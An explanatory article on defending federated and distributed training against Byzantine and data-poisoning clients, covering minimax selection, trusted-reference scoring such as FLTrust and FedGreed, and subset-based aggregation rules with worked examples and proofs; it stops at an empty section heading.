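# Minimax selection of trustworthy participants in distributed training, and when it is justified

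## Distributed training, hostile participants and the meaning of minimax

Distributed training means training one machine-learning model on many computers at once. Usually, a server holds the model, and participants, called clients, use their own data to compute improvements and send them to the server, which merges them. The server generally cannot see the data or watch the computation, so it has little information for detecting a client that has broken down or turned hostile. Minimax selection is a family of methods that choose or weight clients to minimise the worst damage an adversary could do. The name comes from game theory, and researchers have given it to procedures that differ considerably in what they minimise and what they count as the worst case.

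### One round of federated learning

Federated learning is the best-known arrangement of this kind. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed it in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* for phones, whose owners produce useful training data (typed messages, photographs) that they may not want on a company's servers. Training runs in rounds. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current model parameters. Each trains the model on its own data for a few passes and uploads the result. The server then averages the results, weighting each client by its number of training examples, so a client with 200 examples counts twice as much as one with 100. The average becomes the model for the next round.

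An update is what a client sends to the server in one round. It may be a gradient, which measures how the model's error changes as each parameter changes, or it may be the change in the parameters after local training. McMahan and colleagues stated that their work does not address clients that send corrupted updates.

That gap matters more once anyone may join. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter language model trained over ordinary internet links, on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text, without a list of approved participants. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, an older model of similar size that Meta trained in a data centre. Open participation is therefore already practical at this scale, and a server that allows it has to assume that some of its clients are unreliable.

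Plain averaging gives no protection against a hostile client. Suppose five clients with equal weight are training a model with a single parameter, and four honest clients send 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2. If the fifth is also honest and sends 1.0, the average is 1.0. To make the average −10 instead, the fifth client can send −54, because (4 − 54)/5 = −10. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that one client can make the weighted sum equal any vector, whatever fixed, non-zero weights the server uses. The client subtracts everyone else's weighted contributions from its target and divides the result by its own weight.

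Adding honest clients does not prevent this. If 999 of a thousand clients are honest and their values average 1.0, the attacker can send −10,999 and get the same overall average of −10. A larger model does not help either, because the attacker can repeat the calculation for every parameter. The attacker needs only a rough estimate of the total the other clients sent. In the five-client case, an error of 1 in that estimate shifts the result by 0.2.

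An obvious countermeasure is to limit the size of updates. Lidin and colleagues rescale updates relative to their median length before averaging, so that no single participant can dominate. For the five clients, rescaling every update to the median size of 1 changes −54 to −1 and brings the average to 0.6. The model now moves in the right direction, but more slowly than it should because the attacker still affects the average. Several attackers would have a larger effect.

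### Two threat models

How much protection a server needs depends on what a hostile client can do, and the literature mainly uses two assumptions about this. The stronger is that the client is Byzantine, a term from the study of unreliable computer networks in the early 1980s. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, give the current definition, in which Byzantine clients may send any update, may collude, and have access to everything that passes between the honest clients and the server. Blanchard and colleagues assume they also know the server's averaging rule. The definition covers accidents too, such as a stalled machine, because it places no limits on a client's behaviour. The usual notation is n for the number of clients and f for the largest number that may be hostile. The server knows f, or assumes a value for it, but does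 not know which clients are hostile. The ratio f/n is the contamination fraction, ε.

Attackers gain a good deal by colluding. Instead of averaging, a server could adopt the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. One attacker alone cannot do much against this rule, but Blanchard and colleagues show that two can defeat it. Suppose four honest clients again send numbers that add up to 4, the first attacker sends −94, and the second sends −18. The average of all six is then −18, and the average is always the point with the smallest sum of squared distances. The server therefore adopts the second attacker's update, because the first attacker's update has shifted the average to match it.

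The weaker threat model is data poisoning. A poisoning client follows the training procedure, but on corrupted data that the attacker must choose before training starts. It can send only values that some dataset would produce, not an arbitrary number such as −54. If the model's loss function keeps every gradient between −2 and 2, the lowest value the client can send is −2, and the average of the five falls no lower than 0.4.

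Earlier theory gave similar guarantees on the training data against poisoning and Byzantine clients, so it was unclear how much the distinction mattered. Boudou and colleagues proved that the guarantees differ on unseen data. They measure how much a trained model's loss on any one example can change when a single honest training example changes, which bounds the difference between performance on training data and on new data. For convex losses, poisoning adds a term of the order of f/(n − f) to this quantity. Byzantine clients can add a larger term, of the order of the square root of f/(n − f), when f is at least a third of n but bounded away from a half. Below a third, the paper gives an upper bound for the Byzantine case but no strong lower bound. The proof relies on Byzantine clients being able to watch the traffic, notice that an honest example has changed, and switch their behaviour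 in response, whereas a poisoner commits to a dataset at the start.

### Choosing before the round, discarding after it, and weighting

The word "selection" covers operations at different points in the round, and papers do not always make clear which one is meant. Client selection in the older sense happens before local training. *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Client Selection in Federated Learning* (Németh, Lozano and colleagues, 2022) describes a scheme in which the server asks each client for some value, uses the answers to pick a subset, and sends the model only to that subset. The aim is mostly efficiency. One method in the survey asks clients how long a round of training will take them and drops the slow ones, which can reportedly halve the total training time. This is fragile as a defence because the server has not yet seen an update, and a hostile client that wants to take part need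 only report a short time. Németh and colleagues warn more generally that selection opens a new vulnerability, because clients can change their behaviour or data to look more appealing.

The server discards updates after clients upload them, as in the training of Covenant-72B. There, a validator compared the model's loss on small batches of data with and without a client's update, then combined the result with quicker checks and a running ranking to decide whose updates to include in the round. It also compared how much each client's update improved the model on the data assigned to that client and on other data. A client whose update helped more on the other data had probably copied someone else's work, so it received a negative score.

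Weighting is more general than discarding, since discarding a client means giving it weight zero. A selection rule is a procedure that decides which updates enter the average, or with what weight. For example, *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2026) makes the weights part of the optimisation problem, so that training adjusts them along with the model. Blanchard and colleagues proved that weights the server fixes in advance fail against a single attacker, so useful weights have to depend on the updates or on other evidence about the clients.

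Some defences do not select participants at all. *SoK* (2025), a survey of poisoning attacks and defences, separates methods that detect and remove abnormal updates from methods that compute a robust statistic over all of them. The simplest robust statistic is the median, which is 1.0 for the values 0.8, 1.0, 1.0, 1.2 and −54. In a model with many parameters, the server takes the median of each one separately, and the result need not match any client's update or any weighted average of the updates. *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (2025) argues for keeping such standard tools. Its method adds synthetic updates, modelled on one client's update, and then takes a median or trimmed mean (an average that leaves out the extremes).

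### Minimax and the order of moves

Defining the worst case requires a list of the server's possible actions, a list of the attacker's, and a number for the damage caused by each combination of the two. If the attacker's gain equals the server's loss, the game is zero-sum. The server's minimax choice is the action whose largest possible damage is smallest.

Suppose a server can run only one check per round. It can use a size check, which catches a single oversized update, or a duplicate check, which catches several hostile clients that send identical updates of normal size. Each check misses the other attack. An undetected oversized update lowers accuracy by 6 points, and an undetected coordinated attack lowers it by 3. An attack that is caught does not lower accuracy.

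| | Attacker sends an oversized update | Attacker sends coordinated duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Server runs the size check | 0 | 3 |
| Server runs the duplicate check | 6 | 0 |

If the server must commit first and the attacker sees the choice, the size check leads to a loss of 3 and the duplicate check to a loss of 6. The server therefore chooses the size check, and the minimax value is 3. If the attacker commits first, the server answers each attack with the matching check and loses nothing, so the maximin value is 0. In every zero-sum game, going second is never a disadvantage. Formally, this is the max–min inequality, by which the largest loss the attacker can guarantee by moving first is at most the smallest loss the server can guarantee by moving first. The proof is that, for any attack and any check, the smallest loss to which the server could hold that attack is no more than the loss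 the pair produces, which is no more than the largest loss any attack could cause against that check.

A saddle point is a pair of choices from which neither side gains by changing its own. This table has none, because in each of the four cells one side would gain by switching. If the server uses the size check, an attacker sending an oversized update would switch to duplicates. The server would then switch to the duplicate check, the attacker would go back to the oversized update, and the server would go back to the size check.

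The server can also choose its check at random, which game theorists call a mixed strategy (a fixed choice is a pure one). Suppose it runs the size check with probability p. An oversized update then does 6(1 − p) damage on average, and duplicates do 3p. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at p = 2/3. Either attack then does 2 on average, and so does any mixture of them. An attacker who sends the oversized update one time in three, and duplicates otherwise, also does 2 on average whichever check the server runs. So 2 is the value of the game, and the two mixed strategies form a saddle point. *Zero-Sum Games* (Endriss, 2024) gives a formula for the value of any two-by-two game without a pure saddle point, and the result here is the same: (0·0 − 3·6)/(0 − 3 − 6 + 0) = 2.

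Shah notes in lecture slides on the subject that once both sides randomise, it no longer matters who commits first. The server in the example could publish its two-to-one odds without doing any worse, but it must keep each round's draw secret. An attacker who learns the draw is moving second against a pure choice, so the guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee also applies only to the average loss. In a single round, the server that randomises may lose 6, while the server that always runs the size check never loses more than 3. The fixed check may be the better choice where one bad round can do lasting harm.

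Real defences use the same idea. Ramezani-Kebrya, Tabrizian and colleagues (2022), in *MixTailor*, have the server draw its aggregation rule at random from a pool after the updates have arrived. The attacker may know the pool but not the draw. They object to a habit of the field, which is to fix the attack first and then let the server apply a rule to counter it. In practice, they argue, an attacker finds out the rule after a while and tailors the attack to it. That is the difference between maximin and minimax, and a defence that looks good in the first order can fail in the second. (When one side has to commit and the other answers, economists speak of a leader–follower game.)

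However, MixTailor draws every rule with equal probability, which is not in general the minimax choice. In the two-check game, choosing between the checks with equal probability allows an expected damage of 3 from the oversized update, no better than always running the size check. The server has to know the payoffs to find the minimax probabilities, and Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues say that neither side fully knows them in their setting. *Mixed Nash for Robust Federated Learning* (Xie et al., 2024) takes a game-theoretic approach based on simulation.

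The zero-sum assumption is a simplification. In *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026), the payoffs include a deduction for attacking and another for defending. When the deduction for attacking is at least as large as the gain from attacking an undefended server, one equilibrium is that nobody attacks or defends, an outcome the two-check game excludes.

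### When the two orders agree

In the two-check game, randomising closed the gap between 0 and 3. Minimax theorems give conditions that guarantee this. John von Neumann proved the first in 1928, and *On General Minimax Theorems* (Sion, 1958) restates and generalises it. Von Neumann's theorem covers two players who each assign probabilities to a finite list of moves, with a payoff that is linear in each player's probabilities when the other's are fixed. Expected damage always has that form, so every finite zero-sum game has a saddle point in mixed strategies.

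Sion's theorem reaches beyond probabilities, to choices such as weights or vectors. Its conditions are these:

- Each player chooses from a convex set, meaning that any blend of two permitted choices is also permitted. At least one of the sets is compact, which for ordinary lists of numbers means bounded and including its own edges.
- For any level of damage, the server's choices that keep damage at or below that level form a convex set, and so do the attacker's choices that reach at least that level.
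- Neither side loses by a sudden jump when its choices approach a limit and then arrive at it.

Sion gives an example in which the result fails without the last condition. In terms of checks, the attacker picks a number from 0 to 1 and the server picks a setting from 0 to 1. The damage is 0 if the attacker's number is below one half and the setting is exactly 0, or if the number is one half or more and the setting is exactly 1. Otherwise it is 1. The server can always avoid damage if it moves second, but never if it moves first. A setting of 0.5 never prevents damage, whereas tossing a coin between 0 and 1 would halve the expected damage, so an intermediate setting is not equivalent to a random choice.

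Selection rules often fail to meet the convexity and continuity conditions of minimax theorems such as Sion's. Subsets of clients do not form a convex set, because blending two subsets gives a set of weights rather than another subset. A filter with a threshold is discontinuous, because it counts an update in full just inside the threshold and drops it just outside. The loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters, so Sion's theorem does not cover the training run as a whole. Where a minimax theorem does apply, it is usually to a smaller problem inside one round, such as the choice of weights.

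### What the worst case ranges over

Much of the confusion about the term "minimax" arises because papers take the maximum over different things. In some work, such as the two-check game, it is over attacker strategies, and the attacker sends whatever does most harm given the rule. Elsewhere it is over directions in the space of model parameters. Boudou and colleagues study a rule that keeps the set of n − f updates whose largest variance along any direction is smallest, which does not require any client to be hostile. *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Outlier Resilience* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) takes the worst case over data distributions, to guard against data that differ from what the clients hold. In a method by Mohri and colleagues, which Németh and colleagues describe under the heading of fairness, the maximum is over clients, all presumed honest, and training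 favours whichever client the model currently performs worst for.

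## Choosing clients that agree with a trusted reference

*RC-SSFL* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) proposes a "minimax optimization-based client selection strategy". The server holds some trusted data and keeps the clients whose updates agree with what it has learned from that data. Despite its name, the strategy takes no maximum over attackers, data distributions or clients. Other methods make better use of trusted reference data, and some can keep working when most clients are hostile.

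### How the rule works

Liu and colleagues designed the rule for semi-supervised federated learning, in which the server has a limited amount of labelled data and the clients have only unlabelled data. Hospitals might be in this position if they hold lung X-rays that no specialist has had time to annotate. It gives attackers an extra opening, because the clients have to produce their own labels. A round has five steps:

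1. The server trains the global model on its labelled data and sends it to the clients.
2. Each client uses the model to guess labels for its own examples, which is known as pseudo-labelling. It keeps a guess only if the model's confidence is at least 95%.
3. The client trains on the examples it has kept and uploads an update. The model makes its guess from a slightly altered copy of an image (flipped or shifted, for instance), and the client then trains on a more heavily altered copy.
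4. The server adds up all the updates the client has sent so far and scores the sum by its similarity to the server's own.
5. The server keeps the clients whose scores reach a threshold. It merges their updates with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them.

In a 2022 version, the server also weights clients by their accuracy on a test set that it holds.

The main score is cosine similarity, which depends only on direction. It is 1 for two updates that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for opposites. Liu and colleagues use the sum of past updates because they consider it a better guide to a client's reputation. However, a client with a good reputation can then send a harmful update without lowering its score. Suppose that, in a one-parameter model, a client sends an honest update of 1 in each of nine rounds and then −8. The sum is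 still positive, so its cosine similarity is still 1. The geometric median would limit the damage from one such client, but less so if several did this together.

The alternative score is the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of values in the updates, with a minus sign so that a smaller distance gives a higher score. This distance measures how far the values in one distribution have to move to produce the other. A negative distance can never reach the thresholds that Liu and colleagues tested, which run from 0.80 to 0.95, so those thresholds only make sense for cosine similarity. The distribution also doesn't show which parameter each value belongs to. Liu and colleagues assume that the values follow a bell curve centred on zero. If so, a client could reverse its update by flipping the sign of every value without changing the distribution.

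### Why it is not a minimax game

Liu and colleagues begin with the attacker's problem. Let s be a list of +1s and −1s that records whether each parameter of the global model is rising or falling. Let ω be the combined update of the honest clients, and ω′ that of the malicious ones. The attacker wants to maximise sᵀ(ω − ω′), which grows as the malicious update pushes harder against the direction of training. The selection strategy then has two parts:

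- minimise sᵀ(ω − ω′);
- maximise the sum of the clients' similarity scores, counting only scores at or above the threshold.

In the 2020 version, the minimisation is formally over the malicious clients' updates, which the server does not control. In the accompanying explanation, which is easier to follow, the first part means choosing clients whose updates point in nearly the same direction as the global model's, and the second means choosing as many clients as possible whose weights are close to the global model's. The server has both aims, and both reward agreement with the global model. Maximising similarity is the same as minimising its negative, so the two parts could be written as a single minimisation.

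In the two-check game, the server tried to minimize expected damage and the attacker tried to maximize it. The equivalent here would be to choose the selection rule that allows the least damage when the attacker sends the worst updates for that rule. Liu and colleagues' algorithm does not calculate what an attacker would send in response to the threshold. It is a filter with two criteria, so it has no saddle point, and the formula does not bound the worst-case damage. The filter may still be useful, but the case for it rests on experiments.

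### What the experiments tested

The experiments used 100 clients, 30 of them hostile, and gave the server 10,000 labelled images. The datasets were MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. In some runs, each client had images from only two classes. Liu and colleagues tracked accuracy during training and compared selection with a baseline defence, the geometric median without selection. When attackers changed labels on MNIST and the clients' data were uneven, training without selection became unstable or did not converge. With selection, the model kept good accuracy on both datasets.

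The geometric median is a reasonable baseline, but the experiment tested it in a difficult setting. Ten of the 100 clients take part in each round. If the server draws them at random, six or more will be hostile in about 4% of rounds, or roughly ten of the 250. The geometric median offers little protection in those rounds, whereas a filter based on the server's own data does offer protection.

The 2020 accuracy figures without an attack are harder to interpret. On evenly distributed CIFAR-10 data, the full method reached 69.84%, against 65.84% for semi-supervised training with plain averaging. The two methods differ in both selection and averaging, so their effects can't be separated. There is also no result for a model trained only on the server's 10,000 labelled images, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy depends on the clients.

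Liu and colleagues tuned the threshold separately for each dataset, choosing 0.90 for MNIST and 0.85 for CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 63.84% at a threshold of 0.95, 63.25% at 0.90, 64.98% at 0.85 and 64.21% at 0.80. Accuracy doesn't rise or fall steadily with the threshold, so some of the differences may be noise. For a new task, the server would have to find a new threshold, possibly with attackers already present.

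None of the attackers adapted to the rule. In the 2020 tests, some relabelled every "1" as a "7", or every dog as a cat. Others colluded to find the average honest update and added random noise with a variance of 10. Noise on that scale is easy for a cosine filter to catch, because a random vector with many parameters is almost at right angles to any fixed direction. Even so, training was unsteady under the noise attack. An attacker that knew the threshold could look for the most harmful update that still passed, and the experiments don't show how much damage that would do.

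### Scoring updates by direction

*FLTrust* (2020) uses a similar idea with far less data, and its tests do include an adaptive attacker. The server collects a small clean dataset, by default only 100 examples, and trains on it in each round as if it were a client. This gives the server an update of its own to use as a reference. It processes each client's update in three steps:

1. It computes the cosine similarity with the server's update and replaces any negative value with zero. The result is the client's trust score.
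2. It rescales the client's update to the same length as the server's.
3. It averages the rescaled updates, using the trust scores as weights.

Suppose the model has two parameters and the server's update is (1, 0). Two honest clients send (2, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), which get trust scores of 1 and 0.8. One attacker sends (−54, 0), which gets a score of zero. Another sends (60, −80), which gets a score of 0.6 and which the server scales down to (0.6, −0.8). The weighted average is (0.83, 0), compared with (0.91, 0.27) without the attackers. The second attacker cancels the honest clients' movement in the second parameter, but the large size of its update gives it no extra influence.

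Rescaling and removing negative scores were both necessary. In tests on MNIST with 20% of clients hostile, the full method had an error rate of 5% or 6% under every attack. Without the removal of negative scores, error was 28% with no attack and at least 90% under attack. Without rescaling, error rose to 94% under a backdoor attack in which the attackers enlarged their updates. A backdoor attack tries to make the model give a chosen wrong answer whenever an input carries a trigger. With the full method, the trained model gave the attacker's chosen answer on at most 3% of targeted inputs in each of the six datasets.

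The adaptive attacker knew the rule and every client's update, and searched for the updates that would turn the average furthest from its proper direction. With 20% of clients hostile, it raised the error on CIFAR-10 only from 18% to 20%. *FLTrust* reports that the method tolerates up to 90% hostile clients on MNIST. Under the adaptive attack, the limit is lower, between 40% and a little over 60% depending on the dataset. *FLTrust* also acknowledges that stronger attacks may exist, and later work confirms this with attacks that imitate the reference direction.

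### Scoring updates by loss

Direction is an indirect sign of quality. A server with labelled data can instead measure the loss of each client's model on that data. *FedGreed* (Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) ranks the clients' models by this loss. The server starts with the best model and adds the others to the average in order, until an addition no longer lowers the loss. For example, if the best model had a loss of 0.50, the average of the best two 0.44, the best three 0.41 and the best four 0.60, the server would keep the average of three. Ten clients have 1,023 possible non-empty subsets, but this procedure chooses among at most ten of them.

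*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) also scores models by loss, but divides the scores into two clusters. The clustering starts with the lowest and highest losses as centres and assigns every other score to the nearer one. The server averages the models in the low-loss cluster. Like FedGreed, this method does not require knowing how many clients are hostile.

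The clustering experiments used ten clients, five of them hostile, with data spread evenly among them. On CIFAR-10, clustering kept accuracy between 64.9% and 65.5% under three kinds of attack, compared with 67.0% without an attack. Plain averaging fell to 31.8% when attackers changed labels and to 1.9% when they reversed their updates. Multi-Krum, a rule that keeps the updates closest to their neighbours and uses no trusted data, did about as well as clustering in most cases. The exception was label changing on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, where the hostile updates resembled one another more than the honest ones did. On MNIST, Multi-Krum fell to 49.8% while clustering stayed at 98.4%.

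FedGreed was tested with up to eight hostile clients out of ten. When the clients' data differed only moderately and eight clients changed labels, its accuracy was 96.8% on MNIST and 52.5% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 32.8% when the eight added random noise instead, compared with about 64% without an attack. "Robust with 80% malicious clients" therefore fairly describes the results on the easier datasets, but not those on CIFAR-10.

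In both sets of experiments, the attackers acted independently and did not adapt to the rule. Neither set included a backdoor attack, which would be a harder test because a model with a backdoor can perform well on clean reference data.

### Why a majority is no longer necessary

A rule without outside information can only compare clients with one another. If at least half the clients are hostile, they can form a group as consistent as the honest one, and the server can't tell which group to trust. Trusted data let the server score each update separately, so an honest client's score stays the same however many hostile clients join.

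The argument is simplest when the server keeps only the model with the lowest loss on its reference data. That loss cannot be higher than the loss of any honest client's model, because the honest model was also available. Kritharakis and colleagues then allow for imperfect reference data. Suppose the loss on these data differs from the true loss by at most δ for every possible model. Then:

true loss of the chosen model ≤ its reference loss + δ ≤ reference loss of an honest model + δ ≤ true loss of that honest model + 2δ

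If δ is 0.05, the chosen model's true loss is at most 0.10 above that of the best honest client. This bound holds whatever the hostile updates contain, so it is a real worst-case guarantee, unlike Liu and colleagues' formula. It requires only an honest server and one honest client per round, and the FedGreed paper notes that the server could act as that client by training on a separate set of trusted data.

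The guarantee is fairly modest, though. It is relative to a single honest client's model, but clients train together to do better than any one of them could alone. FedGreed keeps the guarantee for reference loss because it accepts an average only if that loss falls. The published sketch of the argument covers a server that keeps one model, but the tested clustering method averages a whole cluster, so the argument does not carry over to it in the same way. Suppose the honest models have losses of about 0.5, several hostile models have losses of 3, and one hostile client sends a model with a loss of 1,000. The two cluster centres start at the lowest and highest losses, about 0.5 and 1,000, so the models with losses of 3 join the honest ones in the average.

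*FLTrust* reaches a similar conclusion by geometry. It rescales every update with a positive trust score to the length of the server's update, and each of these updates is less than 90 degrees away from the server's. Their average can therefore differ from the server's update by at most about 1.4 times that update's length, however many clients are hostile. The paper uses a looser version of this limit to bound how far the final model can be from the best possible one. The proof requires a strongly convex loss, which neural networks do not have, and reference data from the same distribution as the clients' data. The bound shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of reference examples and grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so it would guarantee very little for a large model with 100 examples.

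Trusted data can be enough to identify bad updates even when there are too few examples to train a good model. A server could remove the threat completely by ignoring the clients and training on its trusted data alone, but this gave much less accurate models in experiments. In the *FLTrust* experiments on MNIST, training on the 100 trusted examples alone gave an error of 21%, compared with 5% when the clients took part. *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (2026) reports a similar gap for a newer method that uses 1,500 trusted images. Accuracy was 0.609 with those images alone and 0.913 with clients, even though 60% of the clients were using false labels.

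### When the reference data are small or unrepresentative

Collecting a few hundred clean examples is often practical. *FLTrust* gives the example of Google asking its employees to type on its phone keyboard, and *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) suggests data that an institution already owns, or samples that people have agreed to share and the server's operator has checked by hand. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), the provider trains the model on clean images before the clients join and keeps 1,000 of them. *FL-OA* (2026), however, describes the need for a clean dataset on the server as an obstacle to real use.

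The size of the trusted set seems to matter less than whether it covers all the classes. *FLTrust* found that 100 examples were enough on MNIST and that using 500 helped only slightly. *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* found that, in tests with 60% hostile clients, the size of the trusted set had little effect on the best accuracy as long as the set covered all the classes.

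To test the effect of unrepresentative reference data, *FLTrust* drew a growing share of the 100 reference examples from a single class. The table gives the resulting error rates, and in the attack columns 20% of clients are hostile. Both datasets have ten classes, so a share of 10% is balanced and an error rate of 90% is no better than guessing.

| Share of reference data from one class | Fashion-MNIST, no attack | Fashion-MNIST, adaptive attack | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, adaptive attack |
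|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 14% | 18% | 20% |
| 40% | 12% | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| 60% | 15% | 90% | 21% | 68% |
| 80% | 16% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

At a share of 60%, the model still appears to work well when nobody is attacking, but the adaptive attack ruins it. A server could therefore run for a long time on poor reference data without any sign that its defence had stopped working. *XFED* (2026) found the same pattern on a purchase dataset, where a more biased reference set lowered accuracy and made attacks more effective.

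Balanced reference data can also fail if the clients' own data differ greatly, a condition called heterogeneity. Kritharakis and colleagues gave FedGreed's server 5,000 reference images but distributed the training data so unevenly that many clients saw few examples of some classes. An honest client's model then performs badly on the server's data, and a model full of random noise may do no worse. With only three of ten clients adding noise, FedGreed's accuracy fell to about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 19% on Fashion-MNIST. Multi-Krum reached 80% on Fashion-MNIST in the same conditions without any trusted data, although it was given the number of attackers. FedGreed's guarantee still applied, but it is relative to the best honest client, whose model was of little use here.

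One response is to use several references. *FoggyTrust* (Rassou and Gonzalez, 2026) divides clients into groups with similar data, and an intermediate server computes trust scores within each group, so an honest client with unusual data does not have to match a global average. This requires trustworthy data for every group. If an attacker corrupts the reference data, the argument for doing without an honest majority no longer applies, and *FLTrust* acknowledges that its method may not be robust in that case.

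## Choosing the subset of clients whose worst disagreement is smallest

A server without trustworthy reference data can only compare the clients' updates with one another. If at most f of the n clients are hostile, and f is less than half of n, at least one subset of n − f clients is entirely honest. The server does not know which one, but honest clients work on the same task, so their updates should roughly agree. One family of rules therefore considers every subset of n − f clients, measures the worst disagreement within each, and averages the updates from the subset where that disagreement is smallest.

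### The worst pair and the worst direction

Minimum-diameter averaging measures disagreement by the two members of a subset that are furthest apart. If the updates are x₁, …, xₙ, the rule chooses the subset S* that solves

minimise over subsets S of size n − f: max over i, j in S of ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

and returns its average. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) describes the chosen updates as the "most clumped" ones.

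Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, replaced the worst pair with the worst direction. Their rule, smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA), solves

minimise over subsets S of size n − f: λmax(Σ_S), where Σ_S = (1/|S|) Σ_{i in S} (xᵢ − x̄_S)(xᵢ − x̄_S)ᵀ

Here x̄_S is the average of the updates in the subset S, and Σ_S is their covariance matrix. Its largest eigenvalue, λmax, is the largest variance of the updates along any single direction, which measures the subset's spread.

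Unlike Liu and colleagues' filter, both formulas minimise a maximum, but that maximum is the worst disagreement within a subset of clients, not the worst damage from an attack. Showing that low disagreement also limits that damage requires a separate proof.

The idea comes from robust statistics. In 1985 Peter Rousseeuw proposed the minimum-volume ellipsoid method, which finds the smallest ellipsoid covering a set number of data points and takes its centre as the estimate. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) credits Rousseeuw with minimum-diameter averaging, and El Mhamdi and colleagues with the 2018 proof that it withstands Byzantine clients. Allouah and colleagues call it only "reminiscent" of the ellipsoid method. With one parameter the two methods select the same points, because an ellipsoid on a line is an interval. With more parameters they can differ,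 because a long, thin ellipsoid has a small volume even if its ends are far apart.

### An example with five clients

Suppose a model has one parameter, and four honest clients send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3. Their average is 1.05. A fifth client is hostile, and the server assumes f = 1, so it compares the five subsets of four clients.

If the attacker sends 9, every subset that includes the attacker has a diameter of at least 8, while the honest subset has a diameter of 0.5, so the server drops the attacker and gets exactly 1.05.

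If the attacker sends 1.4, the result is different:

| Client dropped | Diameter of the rest | Variance of the rest | Average of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (honest) | 0.4 | 0.025 | 1.20 |
| 1.0 (honest) | 0.6 | 0.053 | 1.15 |
| 1.1 (honest) | 0.6 | 0.057 | 1.125 |
| 1.3 (honest) | 0.6 | 0.047 | 1.075 |
| 1.4 (attacker) | 0.5 | 0.033 | 1.05 |

With one parameter there is only one direction, so the spread is the ordinary variance. Both rules choose the first row. They keep the attacker, drop the honest client that sent 0.8, and return 1.2, which is off by 0.15.

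Plain averaging would have done better here, since the average of all five values is 1.12, an error of 0.07. But when the attacker sends 9, plain averaging gives 2.64, and its error grows without limit as the attacker sends more extreme values. With SMEA, no value the attacker sends can shift the result by more than about 0.17. SMEA therefore has a somewhat larger error under mild attacks but limits the error under severe ones.

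### Why the chosen average stays near the honest one

The limit holds in general, and researchers state it through a property called (f, κ)-robustness. A rule F has this property if, for any n updates and any subset S of n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · λmax(Σ_S)

The number κ is the robustness coefficient. The definition covers every subset because the server cannot identify the honest one. For the honest subset, it bounds the rule's squared error by κ times the spread of the honest updates, whatever the attackers send. The definition makes no assumption about how the honest updates are distributed.

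Older guarantees held under narrower conditions. For minimum-diameter averaging, *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* gives the condition that √8·f/(n − f) times the typical noise in an honest gradient must be smaller than the true gradient. With 10 attackers among 110 clients, the noise could be up to about 3.5 times the gradient. But the gradient shrinks towards zero as training converges and the noise generally does not, so the condition tends to fail late in training.

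The proof for SMEA compares the chosen subset S* with the honest subset H:

1. Each subset has n − f members, and there are only n clients in total. So each contains at most f clients that the other lacks, and they share at least n − 2f.
2. Let q be the number of clients in S* but not in H, and let Δ be the difference between the two averages. The shared clients cancel out, which leaves (1 − q/(n − f))·Δ = (A − B)/(n − f). Here A adds up how far the clients found only in S* are from the average of S*, and B adds up how far the clients found only in H are from the average of H.
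3. Along the direction of Δ, A − B is a sum of 2q numbers. Its square is at most 2q times the sum of their squares. Those squares are part of the total squared deviations of the two subsets, and each subset's total is at most n − f times its spread.
4. The rule chose S* because no subset has a smaller spread, so the spread of S* is at most that of H. Both totals are therefore at most (n − f)·λmax(Σ_H).
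5. Since q is at most f, combining these steps gives ‖Δ‖² ≤ κ·λmax(Σ_H), with κ = 4f/(n − f) · (1 + f/(n − 2f))².

The fourth step limits how far hostile updates can move the average. They can enter it only if the subset containing them is at least as compact as the honest one, and a compact subset that shares most of its members with the honest one can't have a very different average.

In the example, the client at 1.4 replaces the client at 0.8, so q = 1. The client at 1.4 is 0.2 above the average of its subset, and the client at 0.8 is 0.25 below the average of the honest subset. The second step gives 0.75·Δ = 0.45/4, so Δ = 0.15, as before. The coefficient κ is 16/9 and the honest variance is 0.0325, so by the theorem the error is at most 0.24.

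Minimum-diameter averaging has a similar guarantee, with a shorter proof. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues prove it in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022), using a client that the two subsets must share. Every member of either subset is within one honest diameter of that client, so any member of one is within two honest diameters of any member of the other. At most f clients differ, so the averages are at most 2f/(n − f) honest diameters apart. In the example, this bound is 0.25, almost the same as for SMEA.

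### Why the worst direction gives a stronger guarantee

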